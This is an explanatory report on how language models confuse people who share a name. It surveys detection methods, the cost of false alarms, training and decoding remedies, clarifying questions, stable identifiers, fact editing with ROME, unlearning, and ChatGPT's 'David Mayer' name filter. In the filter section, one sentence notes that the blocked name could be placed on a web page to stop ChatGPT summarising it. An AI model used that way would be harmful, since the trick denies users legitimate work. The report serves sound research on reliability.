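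In their 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues tested a revised version on two older models. Its predictions were right in 18% to 53% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 0% to 5% when the researchers asked the models whether they were confident in the answer they were about to give.

This method is better suited to detecting conflation than the other detectors because it looks directly for a cause of conflation. But it needs access to the model's probabilities and a prompt with a distinguishing word to remove. If the daughter types only "Ellen Marsh", the prompt contains no such word for the name to overshadow.

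### Finding the second candidate

The contrastive check has the best score in the Scientist QA table, but it is also the most awkward to use because it requires a profile of the other entity. Someone who doesn't know that the bookkeeper exists can't supply her profile.

A checker could search for the claim without the person's name. A search for fraud convictions in 2019, for example, could lead to the trial report and so to the bookkeeper. Searching for the name alone could turn up both women. For entities with similar descriptions but different names, the checker could compare embeddings of profiles, as Hu and colleagues did to build their test, and retrieve the profiles closest to that of the entity in the answer.

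Nobody appears to have measured how often these suggestions would find the right rival. They will work worst for private individuals, who may have no profile. A search that finds only one Ellen Marsh is weak evidence that there is only one, so the checker should look for details in the source, besides the name, that tie it to the nurse.

### What false alarms cost

AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, but how useful an alarm is does. Obeso and colleagues' best probes caught about 70% of the false items in long answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. Suppose, generously, that a detector did as well on conflation, and that 20 of every 1,000 answers about people contained a conflation. The detector would flag about 14 of those 20 answers and 98 of the other 980, so about one alarm in eight would be correct.

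| | Conflated answers | Correct answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Alarms | 14 | 98 | 112 |
| No alarm | 6 | 882 | 888 |

Only 14 of the 112 alarms, or one in eight, would be right. If each took five minutes to check, a reviewer would need more than nine hours to find 14 errors and would still miss six. For half the alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag no more than about 1.4% of correct answers while catching 70% of the errors.

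Asking several models and looking for disagreement also produces many false alarms. At least one of the eight configurations in Scientist QA was wrong on 1,489 questions, and all eight were wrong on ten. A user of Gemini with less reasoning who treated any disagreement among the eight as an alarm would catch 63 of its 73 errors, but would also get 1,416 alarms on questions it had answered correctly.

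A system could withhold every flagged answer, which saves the reviewer's time but deprives the user of some correct answers. Obeso and colleagues tried this on short factual questions and found that reducing errors by a meaningful amount required withholding about half of the correct answers. Running the contrastive check only on the 112 flagged answers would take less work than running it on all 1,000, but it would not catch the six conflations that the first detector missed.

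## Reducing conflation through training, decoding and system design

A detector can flag or withhold a conflated answer, but it doesn't make the model better at telling two people apart. To prevent the error, developers can change a model's training, its decoding (how it picks each next word) or the software around it. After a complaint, they can also try to correct the model or block certain answers. Researchers have tested only some of these remedies on conflation itself.

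| Remedy | What the tests measured |
|---|---|
| Training against similar wrong answers | Accuracy on misleading passages, with no separate count of confused entities |
| Adding known facts late in training | Factual errors in general |
| Asking which entity the user means | Questions about shared names, without obscure people |
| Reducing the dominant answer's weight | Artificial facts and altered texts, but no real namesakes |
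| Supplying profiles of all candidates | Choices between similar scientists |
| Using stable identifiers | Apparently nothing yet |
| Checking the finished answer for gaps | Quality of answers in general |
| Editing a model's facts | Damage to related entities with different names |
| Blocking a name | Nothing, though one filter failed in public |

### Training against similar wrong answers

Hard negatives are wrong answers that closely resemble the right one. If a question asks for a town, another town in the same passage is a hard negative. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, the university course project in which 29.9% of errors were entity substitutions, trained a model with hard negatives to rank the right entity above others of the same type.

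Suppose a passage mentions that the nurse lives in Leeds, trained in York and has a sister in Bristol, and the question is where she lives. Software that recognises names, dates and places picks out the other towns, up to a limit of five. The model gives each candidate a score S, and training reduces this loss:

L = −log [exp(S_right) / (exp(S_right) + Σ exp(S_wrong))]

If Leeds scores 5, Bristol 4 and York 2, the fraction is 0.71 and the loss is 0.35. If training moves the scores to 6, 3 and 1, the fraction rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05. The researchers gave this loss and the usual question-answering loss equal weight.

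They tested the result on passages with an added misleading sentence and on ordinary passages.

| Training | Correct, misleading passages | Correct, ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages only | 68.90% | 85.46% |
| With 20% misleading passages | 88.43% | 89.97% |
| With hard negatives as well | 89.89% | 90.73% |

Most of the improvement came from showing the model misleading passages. Hard negatives added 1.46 points, but this gain may not be due to the new loss alone, because training also included passages with swapped entities and gave more weight to questions about entities.

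The paper did not count entity substitutions again after training, so nobody knows how many the method removed. The 29.9% figure also came from a much smaller model, with 14 million weights instead of 110 million. Even that count is uncertain, because one breakdown lists 2,089 errors on 3,560 questions, an accuracy of 41%, but the paper gives 54% for the same model elsewhere.

The method trains a model to read a passage more carefully, which wouldn't directly help a model that answers from its weights. Developers could try the same loss on pairs of similar people, like the scientists in Scientist QA, but no one appears to have done so.

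### Adding known facts late in training

Companies often fine-tune a finished model on their own facts, such as a hospital's staff list. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* that this can make the model less accurate about facts it already knew. They invented 3,000 people, taught a model with 1.5 billion weights about 2,000 of them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about birth years, death years, universities and subjects of study. When all the birth-year questions concerned unfamiliar people, the model's accuracy on the birth years of familiar people was 25%, compared with 55% after fine-tuning on familiar people alone.

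The fine-tuned model paid less attention to the name in the question, which resembles the neglect of a word in overshadowing. The damage also spread mainly through shared wording. In a test with reasoning questions, accuracy fell by about 17% on those with similar wording but a different meaning, and by about 7% on those with the same meaning in different words.

KnownPatch, the proposed remedy, saves some familiar facts for the end of fine-tuning. When these made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy was close to that of a model fine-tuned only on familiar facts. On real facts from Wikidata, it was slightly higher. Saving even 5% for the end gave clearly better results than mixing the same facts in at random. The model's attention to names also recovered. The method takes little extra work because it mostly changes the order of the data, but a developer must first identify which facts are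 familiar to the model.

Every invented person had a unique name, and Dang and colleagues did not check whether a wrong answer was true of somebody else. KnownPatch might reduce conflation between people with different names by restoring attention to those names. To distinguish two women called Ellen Marsh, the model would have to attend to the town instead.

### Training a model to abstain or ask

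Kalai and colleagues attribute guessing partly to how developers grade models, and propose penalising wrong answers and telling the model the penalty. If a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none and a wrong answer loses three, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. The penalty would do little about conflations made with high confidence. On Scientist QA, DeepSeek V3.2 Chat was as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so the penalty would not have led it to withhold wrong answers more often than right ones.

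A shared name gives a model a clearer reason to stop, because the question itself is ambiguous. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 trivia questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised more than half of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. But when told to answer the questions, they asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time, and even less often when the prompt included retrieved passages. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may ask more often.

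Training can improve a model's decision about whether to ask for clarification. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) fine-tuned small models on 3,509 conversations by adding a few trainable weights to each model. Some of the questions in the conversations were ambiguous, some were clear, and some looked ambiguous but were clear in context. For example, "When are the services of this division available?" is clear if the user has already mentioned working in the Northeast division.

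The fine-tuned model decided correctly whether to ask in 96.6% of 383 test cases, compared with 73% for a model that never asks. It also did better than larger models given only instructions, including GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers left the third group out of the training data, accuracy on borderline questions dropped sharply. Some of those questions may have no right answer, since two people who labelled a sample disagreed on four of the 20 borderline questions and none of the other 60.

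He and colleagues also trained the model to match the form of its question to the number of candidates. It briefly describes each of two or three candidates, only lists four to eight, and asks an open question if there are more. The model could therefore ask the daughter, "Do you mean the nurse in Leeds or the bookkeeper in Bristol?" But the system can offer that choice only if its search has found both women. The agents that cancelled the wrong Sophia Silva's flight had no sign of a second reservation, and this training would not have shown them that one existed.

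Training examples about namesakes are easy to produce. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) describes test questions made from Wikipedia entities that share a name. A question that gives only the name counts as ambiguous, and one that identifies a particular entity counts as clear.

### The cost of asking

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured whether asking clarifying questions leads to the right answer. Most of the test questions came from AmbigDocs, the collection about entities that share a name. Another model played a user who had one of the entities in mind, and the assistant could ask this user up to five clarifying questions.

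| Model | Found the intended meaning | Questions asked, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 |
| K2Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | Almost none |

The model that hardly ever asked questions did worst by far, but asking four questions was no better than asking one good one. A single score combined these results, giving one point for the right meaning and deducting for long conversations and unhelpful questions. Gemini and GPT-4.1 tied at about 0.66, even though Gemini was right more often. When the question is whether a nurse has a criminal record, that extra accuracy is worth a slightly longer conversation. Ta and colleagues acknowledge that extra confirmation may be worthwhile when the stakes are high.

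Their simulated users were also easier to help than the daughter would be. The researchers removed obscure people and questions whose wording gave no sign of ambiguity. When the user was vague, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked almost twice as many questions and found the intended meaning less often, 67% of the time instead of 71%.

### Weakening the dominant answer

Developers can also leave the weights alone and change how the model picks its next word. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the overshadowing law, developed a method called CoDA for this. It starts with the masking step described under detection, which removes one token of the prompt at a time to find a word the model is neglecting. It then scores each possible next word y:

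score(y) = log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)

Here X is the full prompt and X′ is the prompt without the neglected word. The table shows invented probabilities for the prompt "Ellen Marsh of Leeds works as a".

| Next word | Probability with "Leeds" | Probability without "Leeds" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| bookkeeper | 0.60 | 0.66 | −0.10 |
| nurse | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.39 |
| footballer | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.79 |

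Ordinary decoding would pick "bookkeeper". CoDA ranks "nurse" higher because adding "Leeds" makes it four times as likely. But "footballer" becomes six times as likely, perhaps because the model associates Leeds with its football club, so CoDA picks that instead. The method can therefore replace a common wrong answer with a rarer one. CoDA considers only words with at least 1% of the top word's probability, but that limit is too low to exclude "footballer".

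The paper's headline gains of 27.9, 13.1 and 18.3 percentage points are each the best result on one benchmark.

| Benchmark and model | Task | Ordinary decoding | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadow, Mistral 7B | Recall a rarer fact made of random tokens | 21.6% | 49.5% |
| MemoTrap, Llama 2 7B | End a proverb with an unusual word, as instructed | 28.8% | 41.9% |
| NQ-Swap, Llama 2 7B | Give the answer in an altered passage, even though it is false | 8.5% | 26.8% |

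On other MemoTrap tasks the gain was as low as 5.5 points, and even in the best results in the table, more than half the answers are wrong. Overshadow comes closest to testing conflation because a more common fact competes with the right answer. None of the benchmarks tests real people who share a name.

CoDA slightly lowered Llama's scores on two general tests, by 1.8 points on HellaSwag and 1.5 on MMLU, and slightly raised them on three others. It needs the probabilities of many possible next words, which companies that sell access to models often don't provide. Finding the neglected word also takes up to 20 additional runs of the model for a prompt of 20 tokens. Users of commercial models can usually request more reasoning instead, which helped most of the models in Scientist QA.

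### Identifiers and candidate profiles

Names are poor identifiers, so a system can instead use stable identifiers, which are codes that belong to one entity and don't change when its name does. Many researchers have an ORCID, a court gives each case a docket number, and nurses in the UK have a registration number. To answer a question about a nurse, the system would first find the nurse's registration number, then fetch only records with that number and keep the number attached to each fact. Software could reject any draft that drew on records with two different numbers, without having to understand the text.

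This system would leave out the report of the bookkeeper's trial, which has no nursing registration number, but it would also leave out a newspaper article about the nurse that didn't give her number. If developers let it fall back on names to find such articles, the original problem would return. Identifiers also can't repair records already merged, such as the "Long Chen" entry in OpenAlex. Nobody appears to have measured how much identifiers reduce conflation in language models' answers.

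There is better evidence for supplying profiles of all the candidates, which nearly eliminated errors in Scientist QA. This makes prompts longer, and someone has to find the candidates first. A model that writes freely about two namesakes could still merge their profiles, so each passage should have a label such as "Ellen Marsh, bookkeeper, Bristol". The document summaries that roughly halved wrong-document retrieval in legal collections could serve as labels.

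### Checking the finished answer

A system can also check an answer after writing it. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (Chong, 2026) tested one such check and three ways of improving the search: adding neighbouring passages, splitting the question into smaller searches, and using the document's table of contents. Chong ran every combination of the four on 24 questions with two models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded each answer from 1 to 5 against a reference answer.

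| Features switched on | Quality | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.60 | 78 seconds |
| Table of contents | 3.90 | 107 seconds |
| All three search features | 4.11 | 103 seconds |
| Check only | 4.31 | 169 seconds |
| All four | 4.35 | 175 seconds |

The check improved quality more than any search feature did, but it alone more than doubled the time taken. Two other models gave lower grades, but their grades also showed that the check helped most.

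The "verification" in the title covers only completeness. The system divides the question into parts, looks for each part in the answer, and searches again and rewrites the answer if something is missing. Average accuracy also rose, from 3.77 to 4.19, but the check does not test whether all the facts concern the same entity.

A completeness check could cause conflation. Suppose the daughter asks about the nurse's career and any criminal record, and the first draft correctly describes her career but doesn't mention a record. The check would flag this as a gap and trigger another search, for "Ellen Marsh" and "conviction", which would bring up a report of the bookkeeper's trial. To prevent conflation, the system would need to compare that report with both women's profiles, as in the contrastive check, before adding anything from it.

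Chong discovered that some internal documents had mistakenly remained in the experiment's search index alongside the five public ones. Two reference answers came from these internal documents, and answers to three other questions cited them. Leaving out all five questions did not change the main result.

### Editing or deleting a person's facts

If a false statement gets past these safeguards and the person complains, the developer may try to change the model's weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced an editing method called ROME. It treats the weights W in one layer as a lookup table. A key k represents a name, and the value Wk represents facts about whoever has that name. To edit a fact, ROME changes W so that the chosen key k* gives a new value v*. The value for any other key k then changes by:

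(v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The matrix C describes how keys normally vary. The fraction is 1 if the two keys are identical and 0 if they are unrelated in this sense. If it is 0.8 for another person, that person's value changes by 80% as much as the intended person's.

ROME takes the key from the last token of the name and averages it over several texts placed before the name. The averaging removes much of the context that could distinguish the two Ellen Marshes, so their keys would probably be almost identical. An edit that removed the fraud conviction from the nurse would then remove it from the bookkeeper too.

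Meng and colleagues measured how much editing a fact damages a model's knowledge of related entities with different names. If an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, they would check whether the model still placed other Paris landmarks in Paris. The unedited model, GPT-2 XL, preferred the true answer to the new one for 78% of these entities. This fell to 40% after ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact, but only to 75% with the ROME editing method. Both methods made the model prefer the new fact for the edited entity. A careful edit can therefore spare most related entities, at least when their names differ and the developer makes only one edit.

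That test can miss some of the damage. *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) describes how editing a model to place the Louvre in Rome also led it to associate Barack Obama with Rome. The problem grows when a developer has many complaints to fix, because a long series of edits can make a model forget earlier edits and other facts.

Deletion has similar side effects. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) taught models about 200 invented authors and then tried to make them forget some. None of the methods they tested deleted the chosen authors effectively, and stronger deletion tended to damage answers about the remaining authors. Deletion may also target the wrong information. If the assistant attributes the bookkeeper's conviction to the nurse, deleting what the model knows about the nurse removes facts that could have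 helped it distinguish the two.

### Blocking a name

A filter outside the model avoids this damage because it leaves the weights unchanged. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI told journalists that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and the company soon unblocked it. Other names also triggered the error, including Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had described as a convicted criminal.

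Such a filter compares text, so it affects everyone with the name. While ChatGPT blocked the name David Mayer, a teacher couldn't have used it to sort a class list that included a pupil with that name. Someone could also have tried to stop ChatGPT from summarising a web page by placing the name on it. The filter also didn't block false statements that described a person without naming them.

OpenAI did not explain which David Mayer the tool was meant for. The name may have been on a list because of an earlier case of mistaken identity. David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester, had spent years dealing with the consequences of a US security list because a wanted Chechen militant had used the same name as an alias.

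A narrower filter could block answers that name Ellen Marsh only when they also mention fraud. That would protect the nurse from this accusation while still allowing other answers about her. But it would also block accurate answers about the bookkeeper's conviction unless the system could tell which Ellen Marsh the answer was about.
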